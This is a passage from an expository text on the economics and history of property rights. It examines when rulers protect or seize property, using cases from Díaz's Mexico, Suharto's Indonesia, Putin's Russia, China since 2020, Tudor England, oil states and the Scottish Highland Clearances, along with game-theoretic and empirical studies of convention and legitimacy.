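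Manufacturing also recovered quickly, although the constitution of 1917 described private property as a privilege and gave workers extensive rights. The chapter *Industry* attributes the recovery to organized labor, which after 1918 replaced the powerful individuals who had protected manufacturers before the revolution. The main union federation backed the government in rigged elections and against armed rebels. In return, its members got higher wages and job security, and the factory owners got tariffs. A president who robbed the factories would have angered the unions as well as the owners.

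Banks fared much worse. The winning side in the civil war closed two thirds of them, printed worthless money and seized the gold and silver reserves of several important banks. Soldiers needed no knowledge of banking to take these reserves. In the 1920s the government rebuilt the banking system on Díaz's model, and a new national bank lent generously to leading politicians, including President Plutarco Elías Calles.

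Some of these industries support the theory better than others. The factions spared the mines largely because they needed the owners' skills, which fits Olson's explanation better than one based on a paid enforcer. Manufacturing is a better test because protection continued there under a new enforcer. But Wasserman complains that the book often states what politicians wanted without citing documentary evidence.

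Ponce Ugolini (2006) objects more broadly that the book studies one country and does not separate property rights from other causes of growth, so it can't show that selective protection kept the economy going. He adds that a few coalitions may have been able to protect most of an economy as simple as Mexico's, but could protect much less of a diversified one.

Industrial output recovered, but the revolution also did much harm that output does not measure. Musacchio and Gómez Galvarriato (2007), in *Public Finance, Foreign Creditors, and the Costs of the Mexican Revolution*, cite an estimate that the revolution reduced Mexico's population by 2.1 million, mostly through deaths. The government stopped paying its foreign debt in 1914. It reached agreements with its creditors in 1922 and 1925 but abandoned both, mainly because it needed the money to fight rebellions. Haber and his coauthors think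 the government gained by defaulting, since its creditors had no effective way to punish it. Musacchio and Gómez Galvarriato think it wanted to pay so that it could borrow again. On either view, foreign lenders had no ally in Mexico who would suffer from a default and could act against it.

### What a connection is worth

The value of an owner's political connections is usually hard to measure because a well-connected firm may also be well run. Fisman (2001), in *Estimating the Value of Political Connections*, avoided this problem by studying Indonesia, where President Suharto had held power for three decades. Six times between 1995 and 1997, bad news or rumors about Suharto's health reached the Jakarta stock market. Such reports threatened a firm's connections without changing how well it was managed.

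Consultants in Jakarta had rated the 25 largest business groups from 1 to 5 by how much their profits depended on political connections. Fisman compared the share prices of 79 firms in these groups and found that the more dependent firms did worse in all six episodes. For each 1 percent fall in the market, a firm lost about 0.28 percentage points more than a firm one step lower on the scale.

Investment bankers told Fisman that the market would probably fall by 20 percent if Suharto died suddenly. A fall that large implies an extra loss of about 5.8 percentage points for each step up in dependence, so the most dependent firms would have lost about 23 points more than the least dependent. Fisman warns that this estimate goes far beyond his data, since none of the rumors was nearly as serious as a sudden death. He also checked whether connected firms simply react more strongly to bad news,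 and found that they did not when Indonesia let its currency float in August 1997.

The share prices show that investors valued connections highly, but not how much of that value came from protection. Suharto's friends also received licenses and contracts, and a firm that expected to lose these would be worth less even if nobody threatened its factories.

Favoritism can support much faster growth than it did in Mexico. Chong-En Bai, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Zheng Song argued in *Special Deals with Chinese Characteristics* (2019) that China grew quickly because local leaders helped chosen private firms get around bad rules and gave them other favors. The leaders gained money or promotion when the firms succeeded. An entrepreneur whom one city turned away could seek a deal in another, and this competition limited the damage from favoritism. Under Díaz's banking law, by contrast, a banker who was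 not a friend of a state's governor could not open a bank there.

Investors without political connections may get protection from courts instead. In *Tying the Autocrat's Hands* (2015), the political scientist Yuhua Wang argued that autocrats accept fair commercial courts when they need investors who lack connections but can easily move their money elsewhere. Foreign companies in China are such investors, and he found that courts worked better where foreign investment mattered more. The same courts offered little protection to people who challenged the government. If he is right, foreign companies get fair hearings because they can leave, and this protection should weaken when the government needs their investment less.

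### When the protection fails

Protection that depends on one patron can end when he loses power. *Does Democratization Promote Competition*, a World Bank working paper, found that firms connected to Suharto lost substantial market share after he resigned in 1998.

The enforcer can also lose power. After the Mexican Revolution, large landowners paid generals to protect their estates, and the arrangement worked for more than a decade. But the generals had become much weaker by the time Lázaro Cárdenas became president in 1934, and they could not stop his government from redistributing land on a large scale.

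Third, the arrangement is weaker if the ruler can do without the owner. In the banking example, the governors revolt because a seizure ends their payments. If the ruler could run the bank equally well himself, he could keep paying them 20 a year, and they would have no reason to defend its former owners. Paying for protection therefore works best for an owner whose skills or contacts produce the income, and less well for the owner of an oil field or a gold mine, where the income depends much less on the owner.

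### Russia from Yukos to the wartime seizures

Mikhail Khodorkovsky gained control of the Russian oil company Yukos in the mid-1990s, when President Boris Yeltsin's government sold valuable companies cheaply to bankers whose support it needed. By 2003 Yeltsin had left office, oil prices had more than doubled from their low in 1998, and Khodorkovsky was funding opposition parties. Police arrested him that October. The authorities then sent Yukos enormous tax bills, and in December 2004 the state auctioned Yukos's main production unit to an unknown company. Rosneft, the state oil company, bought that company within days and kept the wells running.

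In 2014 an arbitration tribunal in The Hague concluded that Russia had meant to bankrupt Yukos and take its assets. It awarded the former majority shareholders about $50 billion, which Russia refused to pay. The tribunal could establish that Russia owed the money but had no means of punishing it for the seizure.

President Vladimir Putin also weakened the people inside Russia who might have defended an owner. From 2005 he chose the regional governors, whom voters had previously elected. A governor who owes his job to the president is unlikely to confront him over a local factory. Political loyalty gave owners only limited protection. Vladimir Yevtushenkov had stayed out of opposition politics, but his company lost the oil producer Bashneft to the state in 2014.

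Seizures became much more common after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Prosecutors have asked courts to seize companies because of alleged corruption, an owner's foreign residence or flaws in privatizations from the 1990s. In September 2023 Putin promised that the government would not reverse the privatizations, but the lawsuits continued. In October 2024 the Constitutional Court ruled that time limits on legal claims do not protect owners in corruption cases. In July 2025 Reuters reported an estimate by the Moscow law firm NSP that the authorities had taken assets worth 3.9 trillion rubles, or about $50 billion, in three years.

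Konstantin Strukov, who controlled the gold producer Yuzhuralzoloto, was among the owners who lost their property that month. He was a deputy speaker of his regional assembly and belonged to the ruling party. Gold was trading near record prices, and the mines could keep producing without him.

Foreign owners have faced a different form of expropriation. Since October 2024, those who want to sell and leave have had to accept a discount of at least 60 percent, and the government has also required a payment of 35 percent of the business's market value. A seller who bears both costs keeps at most 5 percent of that value.

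The war helps explain this change because it has made the government less patient. Western sanctions also made it harder for rich Russians to move their wealth abroad, so the government had less reason to fear that they would leave. But the government has resold some of the seized companies to other private owners. It seems to be replacing the people it protects, and the new owners are no safer than the old ones if their usefulness ends.

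### China's private firms since 2020

In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group from selling shares to the public, two days before trading was due to start. Its founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticized financial regulation the previous month. In 2021 the government barred companies that tutored schoolchildren in core subjects from making a profit, which wiped out most of the industry's market value.

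Each measure had a plausible public purpose, and neither was an outright seizure. Regulators worried about the risks in Ant's lending, and many parents resented the cost of tutoring. Shareholders in the tutoring companies nevertheless lost most of their money without compensation. The special deals that had helped private firms grow came largely from local leaders, who cannot protect a company from the central government.

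Local governments became a threat themselves when their income from land sales fell after 2021. Some sent police to other provinces to detain business owners and freeze their companies' money, a practice that Chinese critics call "deep-sea fishing". A city that takes a local company's money loses future taxes and jobs, but if the company is in another province, that province bears the loss. Even a city government that cares about future revenue therefore has little reason to hold back.

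China's Private Economy Promotion Law took effect in May 2025. It promises private companies equal treatment and requires officials to stay within legal limits when they freeze assets or act outside their own region. It also affirms the Communist Party's leadership. The law could restrain local officials, because the central government can dismiss them and suffers when they frighten investors across the country. It does much less to make the central government's own promises credible, since nobody can punish it for breaking them. Private investment fell in 2025, but a long housing slump was also reducing it, so the fall is weak evidence of whether owners believed the law's promises.

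### Who pays for selective protection

In Mexico, the two privileged banks restricted credit to keep their profits high, so everyone who needed a loan helped pay for the bankers' security. Maurer estimated that this cost Mexico 1.6 percent of its gross domestic product every year under Díaz, a figure that Wasserman calls "staggering". Maurer also suspected that the fastest-growing companies were the best connected rather than the best run. Some industries survived only because tariffs protected them from competition.

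Even a ruler who saw the damage would have found it difficult to end these privileges. In the banking example, if competition had cut the governors' share from 20 to 10 a year, the bank would have become worth robbing. The privileges also shut out rising middle-class entrepreneurs, who could not get loans because they did not belong to a banker's circle. This was one reason some of them joined the revolution.

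People with no profits to share with officials had no protection for their property. Under Díaz, many villages lost communal land to neighboring estates. Subsistence farmers earned no monopoly profits, so their village could not pay a governor as much as an estate owner could for a favorable ruling in a dispute.

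## Convention, legitimacy and belief

Subsistence farmers in Díaz's Mexico could neither fight for their land nor pay anyone to fight for it. Yet weak people keep their property in many places, and their neighbors often leave it alone even when nobody is watching. Several theories explain this without referring to what a ruler earns. In one, respect for property is a convention, a rule that each person does best to follow as long as others do. Theorists of legitimacy argue that people respect an owner's claim, or a government's decision about it, because they believe it is rightful, even when they would gain by ignoring it. An ideology is a broader set of ideas about how society works and what is fair, and it influences which claims people regard as rightful.

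### Fight if owner, yield if not

David Hume, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), compared property to two men rowing a boat. Each pulls his oar because the other does, although neither has promised anything. In the same way, people leave each other's goods alone because they expect the same in return, and the rule grows stronger as they learn how much trouble comes from breaking it. On this account, the rule can come before any governing authority. Krier (2008), in *The Evolution of Property Rights*, contrasts it with the view of Hobbes and Locke that secure property needs such an authority.

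The biologist John Maynard Smith turned a similar idea into a game about animals. Two animals want the same territory, which is worth 2. Each can either fight or make a show of aggression and retreat if the other attacks. If both fight, each has an even chance of winning the 2 or suffering an injury that costs 4, so each averages −1. If only one fights, it gets the whole territory and the other gets nothing. If neither fights, they share the territory and get 1 each.

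Now suppose most animals follow the rule "fight if owner, yield if not", and each animal is the owner in half of its encounters. The table gives the payoff from meeting a follower of the rule.

| Strategy | When owner | When intruder | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Always fights | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Never fights | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

An aggressor gains nothing extra as an owner, because a follower would have yielded anyway, and it loses on average as an intruder. A pacifist shares territory that it could have kept. Neither does as well as the followers, so the rule is stable. Without the rule, each animal would fight in half its encounters, and the average payoff would be 0.5. The rule doubles that payoff by preventing fights.

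In *The Economics of Rights, Co-operation and Welfare* (1986), the economist Robert Sugden applied this game to people, with learning in place of natural selection. He also argued that such conventions can become moral norms. People who follow the rule do worse when they meet an aggressor, so they want others to follow it too and resent anyone who breaks it. In time they come to see breaking it as wrong.

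### An intruder who always wins

The game assumes that the two sides are evenly matched. If the intruder instead wins a fight with probability *w*, attacking an owner who fights back is worth

2*w* − 4(1−*w*) = 6*w* − 4,

while yielding is worth 0. The rule therefore restrains any intruder whose chance of winning is below two thirds, so it can survive a fair amount of inequality.

The convention cannot survive an intruder who always wins unhurt. Such an intruder gets 2 from every encounter by taking the property, but averages only 1 by following the rule. The owner would lose 4 by fighting, so does better to give up the property. Sugden's explanation of how a convention becomes a moral norm is also unconvincing here, because the stronger side has no reason to care whether weaker people respect the rule if they would yield anyway. The stronger side might still want the rule for disputes with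 its equals.

Hume accepted this limit. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagined rational creatures living among people but too weak ever to make people feel their resentment. He wrote that people should treat such creatures gently out of humanity but would not be bound by justice toward them, and that the creatures could own no property. He thought Europeans had imagined themselves to be this much stronger than American Indians and had abandoned both justice and humanity in dealing with them.

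The rule is also harder to sustain when property is valuable. When the two sides are evenly matched, an intruder gains by attacking if the prize is worth more than the harm from an injury, which is set at 4 here. Krier points out that this reverses a well-known argument by the economist Harold Demsetz, who held that people create property rights when resources become more valuable. Demsetz's example was an Indian people in Labrador who divided their hunting land into family territories after European traders began buying beaver furs. The two arguments are compatible if people respond to rising values by organizing a better defense, which makes an attack more dangerous.

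The rule can also break down among people who never own anything. In the game, everyone is an owner half the time and so gains from the rule. *Possession is Nine-Tenths of the Law* (Fabbri, Rizzolli and Maruotti, 2020) cites the biologist Alan Grafen's "desperado effect", in which an animal that always loses under the rule eventually has no reason to respect it. If an injury reduces such an animal's payoff by only 1, because it had so little to lose, attacking an owner is worth 0.5 on average and yielding is worth nothing.

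### Tests on animals and people

The opposite rule, "yield if owner, fight if not", is just as stable in the simple game. But a survey of 100 papers on animal contests, which Fabbri and colleagues cite, found the ordinary rule in 84 species and the opposite rule in only one. Under the opposite rule, owners might not keep anything long enough to benefit from it.

Owners may also fight harder. Eswaran and Neary (2011) argue in *An Economic Theory of the Evolutionary Origin of Property Rights* that natural selection gave people an innate sense that they own what they first possess or produce, because this sense gave them an advantage over rivals who tried to take those things. That would help explain why property is so common, but an owner's determination matters little to an intruder whom the owner cannot hurt. *Convention and the Origins of Ownership* (2022) also casts doubt on whether convention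 is enough. In the models it examines, ownership rules rarely evolve when little is at stake. They become common when much is at stake, but are then less purely conventional.

*Effects of Ownership Intuitions on Allocations in the Dictator Game* (Christner, 2012) describes several animal studies that compare possession with strength. Male speckled wood butterflies compete for patches of sunlight, and the resident always won. When a researcher removed the resident and let another male settle for ten seconds, the newcomer won when the first male returned. Strength mattered more among baboons. Dominant males took a can of food from females in two thirds of the trials but never from other males. Dominant long-tailed macaques always contested a tube of raisins fixed to an immovable object, but never one that a weaker macaque could hold and move. Some strong animals therefore defer to weaker possessors,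 though the macaques may have done so to avoid being bitten.

Peter DeScioli and Bart Wilson tested the rule on people in *The Territorial Foundations of Human Property* (2011). Participants controlled figures in a virtual landscape, where they could gather food worth real money and fight each other for it. When the food grew in rich patches, the figure that arrived first was more likely to win a fight. When the food was spread evenly, severe fights were rare and the rule did not emerge. People seem to have followed the rule where it helped them avoid damaging fights, as the theory predicts.

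Fabbri and colleagues had 474 people play the game with a prize of 50 tokens and an injury of 100, the same ratio as in the example above. Participants belonged to groups of six and met a randomly chosen member of their group in each of 30 rounds. In some sessions, one player in each pair started with the tokens, either as a random gift or by winning a short task. In others, the players differed only in whether the computer labeled them red or blue. Possession settled disputes better than color did, although in theory both can work equally well, and the possession rule always favored the possessor. Players coordinated best when the possessor had earned the tokens, which suggests that this rule may protect an heir or a lucky finder less than someone who worked for the property.

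All these players could hurt each other. In other experiments, one player can take money from another who can do nothing about it. Fabbri and colleagues report ample evidence that people who could take the money still respect possession to some extent. Fear of a fight cannot explain their restraint, although concern about what the experimenters would think might explain some of it.

### Accepting a government's right to decide

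Max Weber argued that rulers cannot rely on fear and material reward alone, so they try to make people believe in their right to rule. He distinguished three kinds of authority, based on tradition, a leader's exceptional personal qualities, and legally enacted rules. A modern land title depends mostly on legal authority. Neighbors accept it because the proper office issued it by the proper procedure, even if they think its owner has too much land.

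The political scientist Margaret Levi applied a similar idea to taxes in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988). She called tax payment "quasi-voluntary" when people choose to pay but know the government can punish those who don't. They are willing to pay if they think the government keeps its side of the bargain and other taxpayers pay too.

Suppose 100 people owe 10 each, and collecting from someone unwilling costs the ruler 4. If 80 pay willingly, he keeps 920. If he then seizes a farm worth 100 and the number of willing payers falls to 20, he keeps 680. He loses 240 a year for a single gain of 100. His subjects' beliefs protect the farm only by affecting his revenue, so a ruler with enough money from other sources could ignore them. Levi's account is therefore closer to Olson's than it first appears. Legitimacy protects property independently of revenue only when it affects what the ruler himself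 is willing to do, or what other people are willing to do for him.

Tom Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) provides evidence that such beliefs affect conduct. His team interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone in 1984, and 804 of them again a year later, asking how often they broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding, littering and shoplifting. People who thought the authorities legitimate obeyed more, even after Tyler allowed for their fear of getting caught. Their own sense of right and wrong mattered more than legitimacy did. People were also more likely to accept the authorities if they thought the police and courts used fair procedures, whether or not they had won their own case.

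The survey relied on people's own reports of minor offenses, and someone who wants to appear law-abiding may exaggerate both their obedience and their respect for the police. It also measured whether citizens obey a government, so it gives only indirect evidence about whether a government would obey its own rules.

### Why the Tudors needed Parliament

Greif and Rubin (2022), in *Political Legitimacy in Historical Political Economy*, treat legitimacy as an integral part of governance. They have also used it to explain why Parliament was important long before the settlement of 1688. Henry VII, the first Tudor king, won the throne in battle in 1485 but had a weak hereditary claim. He turned to the pope, who confirmed his right to rule and threatened to excommunicate subjects who disobeyed him.

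Henry VIII lost this support when he broke with Rome in the 1530s. He needed approval from another body that could plausibly refuse, since people would learn little from the approval of his own servants. He turned to Parliament and asked it to approve his decisions on religion, marriage and the succession. New laws included a statement that they rested on Parliament's authority. Parliament passed an average of fewer than 8 acts a year before 1529 and more than 30 a year afterwards.

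A king who needs approval has to give something in return, so Parliament gained influence over policy. The Stuarts inherited both this stronger Parliament and a much better hereditary claim, which gave them a reason to weaken Parliament. In the 1630s Charles I collected ship money, a charge with medieval precedents. He had a legal argument for it, but many of his subjects regarded it as illegitimate. On this account, Parliament could later resist the crown partly because earlier kings had taught people to see parliamentary consent as necessary.

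Legitimacy and power are hard to tell apart in this history. The speed of coronations, for example, could reflect either. Before 1688, adult sons of the previous monarch were crowned after 164 days on average, and other heirs after only 40. Heirs with weak claims may have hurried because they wanted people to believe in their right to rule. But they also had more rivals, and a public ceremony shows potential rebels that the country's powerful men have already chosen a side. That would deter rebels even if nobody cared who had the right to rule.

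Approval can also make it easier to take property. Parliament passed the acts under which Henry VIII took the monasteries' land. The monks had held some of it for centuries, but legitimacy did not protect them once the king had a recognized way to declare the seizure lawful.

### Ideas and incentives

In *Structure and Change in Economic History* (1981), North argued that self-interest alone cannot explain why property is secure. People often pass up chances to cheat or steal when nobody would catch them, and no government could afford to watch everyone. He concluded that protecting property costs a government much less when an ideology convinces people that the system is fair.

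The economist Deirdre McCloskey thinks North and his followers still overstated the importance of incentives. In *Bourgeois Dignity* (2010), she argued that property had been secure in England for centuries before the Industrial Revolution, and in other places that did not industrialize, so better property rights cannot explain why growth began when it did. She also thought the gains from better incentives were far too small to explain a rise in income per person of at least sixteenfold. In her view, growth began because people in northwestern Europe started to speak of merchants and inventors with respect and left them free to try new things.

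Clark's finding that the events of 1688 had no visible effect on the English land market supports the first part of this argument. The second part is harder to test because merchants were also becoming richer and more powerful, and people may have begun to respect them for that reason. McCloskey's theory is also mainly about why people innovate. A ruler might find it harder to rob merchants whom everyone admires, but McCloskey's evidence on growth does not show that admiration restrained anyone.

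### Squatters who became owners

If owning property changes what people believe, belief is less independent of interest than McCloskey's account requires. Di Tella, Galiani and Schargrodsky (2007), in *The Formation of Beliefs*, tested whether ownership has this effect in a poor settlement outside Buenos Aires. In 1981 about 1,800 families occupied wasteland that they thought belonged to the state, but it had thirteen private owners. In 1984 the province passed a law to expropriate the land, compensate the owners and give the squatters title. Eight owners accepted the compensation, and five went to court.

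Families on the first eight tracts received titles from 1989. Most of the others were still waiting two decades after the occupation because the lawsuits were unresolved. The families on the different tracts had been similar when they arrived, and the squatters could not have known in 1981 which owners would sue, so chance determined which of them became legal owners.

*Property Rights and Beliefs*, a 2004 draft by Di Tella, Galiani and Schargrodsky, reports the results of a 2003 survey of families in the settlement. The interviewers did not know the purpose of the study. The researchers focused on 313 households that had arrived before the owners made their decisions.

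| Belief | Without title | With title |
|---|---|---|
| A person can succeed alone, without a large group | 32% | 44% |
| Money is important for happiness | 49% | 67% |
| Other people can be trusted | 30% | 41% |
| People who work hard end up better off | 74% | 79% |

The last difference was too small to distinguish from chance. On average, people without title gave 1.84 of the four market-friendly answers and people with title gave 2.30, compared with 2.34 in the general population of Buenos Aires. Differences in income, education and house size did not explain the effect.

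The design provides fairly convincing evidence that title caused the change, although the chance element came from the decisions of only thirteen owners. None of the four questions covered respect for other people's property. Still, the result suggests that a government can create supporters of private property by giving people some, and that it may lose supporters when it takes property away. In this case, the state gave the new owners land that it had taken from other owners, with compensation.

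### Whose property people believe in

The powerful can also change beliefs more directly, through propaganda. *Reality versus propaganda in the formation of beliefs about privatization* examines how people judged a privatized water company. Those who had gained access to water through its investments rated the privatization 0.8 points higher on a ten-point scale, relative to other privatizations. Reminding people of the government's propaganda against privatization almost eliminated this difference. The propaganda seemed to have less effect where people had seen the company invest. However, these were survey answers, which a brief reminder may change without changing lasting beliefs.

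A strong belief in property can still exclude many people, because those without power have little influence over who counts as an owner. *From Masters of Slaves to Lords of Lands* (2025), a history of ownership in the Western world, argues that norms of social dominance largely governed early property. People's rights to use land depended on their rank, and in some societies the main form of property was other human beings. When the British Parliament compensated only the slaveholders in 1833, it was respecting property as its members understood it.

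Beliefs can constrain the powerful as well as reflect what they want. A ruler cannot seize much property by himself, so he depends on the beliefs of the people who would do it for him. Hume argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741) that a sultan might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but had to lead his guards by their opinion. A ruler can threaten one guard with another, but he cannot use force on all of them at once. James II faced this problem when his officers deserted in 1688.

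Suppose a seizure needs the cooperation of ten officials, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of refusing because he thinks it wrong. The chance that all ten cooperate is only 35 percent. If the ruler needs just two officials, it is 81 percent. This calculation is only a rough guide, because real officials watch each other and a ruler can replace those who refuse. Still, it shows that a fairly uncommon scruple can matter when an order requires many officials, and matters much less when it requires only a few.

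Officials may also believe that taking property is right. Lev Kopelev, later a Soviet dissident, helped confiscate grain from Ukrainian peasants during the famine of 1932–33. He wrote in his memoirs that he saw their suffering and persuaded himself that the cause required it.

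## What happened where the powerful stopped needing people

The rulers in earlier sections often held back because they needed something from the people they could have robbed. In some places that need later shrank. Oil income meant some governments no longer had to rely on taxing their populations, sheep farmers offered Highland landlords more rent than their existing tenants could pay, and in the late twentieth century rich countries stopped relying on mass armies.

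### Taxpayers who could leave

Around 1910 Mubarak Al-Sabah, the ruler of Kuwait, raised taxes to pay for his wars. Several leading pearl merchants moved to Bahrain in protest. Kuwait's economy depended largely on pearls, so Mubarak dropped the taxes and persuaded the merchants to come back.

Bates and Lien (1985), in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, explain why people like these merchants win a say over policy. Suppose a king taxes wealth at 30 percent, and merchants and landowners each own 100. He can see the landowners' fields, so he collects 30 from them whatever he does. The merchants can hide their money or send it abroad. They declare 40 if he fights a war that ruins their trade and 80 if he keeps the peace, so he collects 12 from them in wartime and 24 in peacetime. He therefore gains 12 by doing what the merchants want, but would gain nothing by doing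 the same for the landowners. Bates and Lien developed their model with the rise of western Europe's parliaments in mind.

In *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation*, Boucoyannis (2015) argues that England fits this account badly. Thirteenth-century kings summoned nobles to Parliament because they held land from the crown, and penalized those who stayed away without permission. The kings also ordered towns and counties to send representatives with full power to bind them. Sending a knight could cost a county twice his daily pay for military service, so Parliament began as a burden that only a strong king could impose. In France, local groups were strong enough to bargain hard over taxes, and national representation never took hold.

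She argues that English nobles supported Parliament because they could not escape the taxes it set. She accepts that bargaining may have become important once parliaments existed, so her account is consistent with William's yearly dealings with Parliament in the 1690s. Both theories imply that a group loses influence when the ruler stops taxing it, either because he has less reason to listen to the group, as in Bates and Lien's theory, or because the group has less reason to make him listen, as in hers.

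### Governments that live on oil

A rentier state lives mainly on resource income or other rents instead of taxing its population's work. Usually only a small part of the population helps produce this income. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) collected several reasons why such a state might avoid sharing power. It can keep taxes low, buy support, prevent independent groups from forming and pay for a larger security force.

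Ross tested the idea with data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He used each country's oil exports to predict its score on a ten-point democracy scale five years later, allowing for its income, its earlier score and several other differences. Relying on oil as heavily as Kuwait or Nigeria did lowered the predicted score by 1.5 points. Exports of food and other crops, which employ far more people, had no such effect.

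The evidence that taxes explain this result is weaker. When Ross controlled for the share of revenue that came from personal, corporate and sales taxes, the estimated effect of oil fell by only 17 percent. He also cites the political scientist John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxes in the Middle East caused revolts but did not lead to demands for democracy.

Countries with oil also differ from countries without it in ways that no list of controls can fully capture. Haber and Menaldo (2011) therefore compared countries with their own past in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, using data going back to 1800. Among 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, they found only 8 in which democracy tended to be lower when resource income was higher. Democracy tended to be higher in 19, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. Ross had already reported in a footnote to his own paper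 that oil's effect was no longer statistically significant in this kind of comparison.

In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Andersen and Ross reanalyzed Haber and Menaldo's data and argued that the earlier analysis had averaged two very different periods. Before the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced the companies to accept new contracts. By one estimate, governments received half of the profits in the early 1960s, and the seizures had raised their share to 98 percent by 1974.

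Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, dictatorships without oil did so more than twice as often as those with it. Andersen and Ross also objected that many oil states had become more democratic only because most of the world had, and had changed much less than other countries. Comparing an oil state only with its own past hides this difference.

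Andersen and Ross's argument is persuasive because the same resource had different effects depending on who received the money. The size of the effect is much less certain. If the break came in 1980, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's score by about 1 point out of 100 over five years. If it came in 1984, the drop was 4.7 points. They admit they cannot prove that nationalization caused the change. The end of the Cold War, for example, may have weakened dictators without oil, whom foreign powers had less reason to protect.

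Ross, in *The Oil Curse* (2012), estimated that after nationalization, oil-rich countries were 50 percent more likely to have autocratic governments. Latin America is an exception. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports Thad Dunning's finding that Latin American dictatorships were more likely to become democratic if they had oil.

All these studies measure democracy, and a country can become less democratic without property owners losing anything. A government with plenty of oil money has less to fear from angry taxpayers, but it also has less need to take their property. The foreign companies that pumped the oil were at greater risk of losing theirs.

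In *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011) studied seizures of oil companies between 1960 and 2006. Governments were more likely to nationalize when oil prices were high and political institutions were weak. According to their VoxEU summary, this also held within countries, so a given government was more likely to take an oil company when the limits on its power had weakened.

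To see why the price matters, suppose a government would run an oil field badly and earn 5 a year less from it than it now collects in taxes. With a discount factor of 0.8, losing 5 in every later year equals losing 20 today. Seizing the field is therefore not worthwhile if the company's profit this year is 10, but it becomes worthwhile if a price rise lifts that profit to 30. Both sides would be better off if the company kept the field and handed over 15 of its windfall. But in the model the company cannot commit to pay such high taxes, and the government cannot commit not to seize the field, so Guriev and colleagues find that nationalization happens even though it is wasteful.

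### Workers worth coercing

The economist Evsey Domar argued in *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970) that scarce labor can lead landowners to take away workers' freedom, even though competition among employers usually strengthens workers' position. If land is free, peasants can farm for themselves, and nobody will work for a landlord at a wage that leaves him a profit. A landowning class that does no farming can then survive only by tying peasants to the land.

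A hypothetical worker produces 10 and needs 3 to live. If he could keep all 10 by farming free land, a landlord would have to pay him 10 to hire him. A landlord who holds him by force pays him only 3 but also has to pay for guards, so force is more profitable if the guards cost less than 7.

| Situation | Landlord gains by hiring | Landlord gains by force |
|---|---|---|
| Free land, and guarding costs 2 | 0 | 5 |
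| Free land, but guarding costs 8 because towns shelter runaways | 0 | −1 |
| Scarce land, a wage of 3, and guarding costs 2 | 7 | 5 |
| As above, but the worker now produces only 2 | −1 | −3 |

Domar's main case was Russia, which acquired vast amounts of land in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. The government paid its cavalrymen with estates, which were worth little without peasants to work them, so it restricted peasants' right to leave. A law code of 1649 bound them permanently and let landlords recover runaways no matter how long ago they had fled.

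England after the Black Death does not fit this pattern, as Domar acknowledged. The plague killed at least a third of the population in 1348–50, which made labor scarce. Parliament tried to hold wages at their old level, but serfdom had almost disappeared by 1500. In much of eastern Europe, by contrast, landlords short of workers eventually imposed harsher obligations.

Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky offered an explanation in *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011). In their model, labor scarcity makes coercion more profitable by raising the value of what workers produce, but also more difficult by improving what they can earn elsewhere. The outcome depends on which effect is stronger. An English serf who ran away could find a town or another landlord eager to employ him, while many eastern peasants had fewer places to go.

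Being needed therefore protects workers only if they can also leave or resist. Workers who are no longer needed are still in danger. The landlord in the last row of the table has no reason to force them to work, but he also has no reason to let them stay on his land.

### Sheep in place of tenants

The Highland Clearances came close to this situation. Landlords in northern Scotland evicted tens of thousands of tenants between the mid-eighteenth and mid-nineteenth centuries. Clan chiefs had once needed tenants as soldiers, and a chief's standing depended on how many men he could raise. After the British army defeated a rebellion at Culloden in 1746, the government disarmed the clans. Chiefs then needed money more than fighters, and sheep farmers offered much higher rents than small tenants could pay.

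Managers of the Sutherland estate moved thousands of people from inland valleys to small coastal plots between 1807 and 1821. In 1814 men working for Patrick Sellar, an estate official who was about to rent the land for sheep, burned house timbers so that the tenants could not return. A jury acquitted him of causing deaths during the evictions.

On Scotland's western coast and islands, landlords at first wanted to keep their tenants. War with France had interrupted imports of an alkali used to make soap and glass, and islanders could make a substitute by burning seaweed. The work required many people, so landlords gave families plots too small to live on, which forced them to gather seaweed as well. Landlords also supported an 1803 law that made emigration more expensive. When trade resumed after the war, the price of seaweed ash collapsed. Landlords then began paying tenants to leave, and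 some forced them to. In 1851 the owner of South Uist and Barra shipped more than 1,500 people to Canada, including some his agents had hunted down.

The law recognized only the landlords as owners, so the evictions were not legally expropriation. But many tenants believed that generations of living on clan land and fighting for the chief had given them a hereditary right to stay. Some chiefs still felt bound by the old relationship. Norman MacLeod spent so much on feeding people on his Skye estates during the potato famine of the 1840s that he ruined himself and had to take a clerk's job in London. His belief in that obligation restrained him, but such beliefs did not restrain enough other landlords to prevent the evictions.

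The crofters, as these small tenants were called, eventually won security through politics. They refused to pay rent and occupied land in the early 1880s, and many of them got the vote in 1884. An act of 1886 gave them secure tenure and let a commission set fair rents. The landlords' need for their labor had not grown, but the government had to deal with their protests and votes.

### From mass armies to professional ones

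According to a story often told in the Highlands, recruiters for the Crimean War came to Sutherland in 1854 and found hardly any volunteers. The men told them to send sheep to fight instead. A government that needs willing soldiers has a reason to offer them something in return.

Several governments offered the vote. Swedish reformers campaigned for "one man, one gun, one vote" after the country introduced conscription in 1901, and nearly all men could vote by 1909. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to almost all men over 21 and to soldiers from 19, while disqualifying conscientious objectors for five years. But military service did not guarantee political rights. Prussia conscripted men from 1814 and kept an electoral system that favored the rich until 1918. Black Americans fought in both world wars and returned to Southern states that stopped them from voting. Soldiers, like the captains in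 Myerson's model, are most valuable before victory, so rulers can easily break a promise to reward them later.

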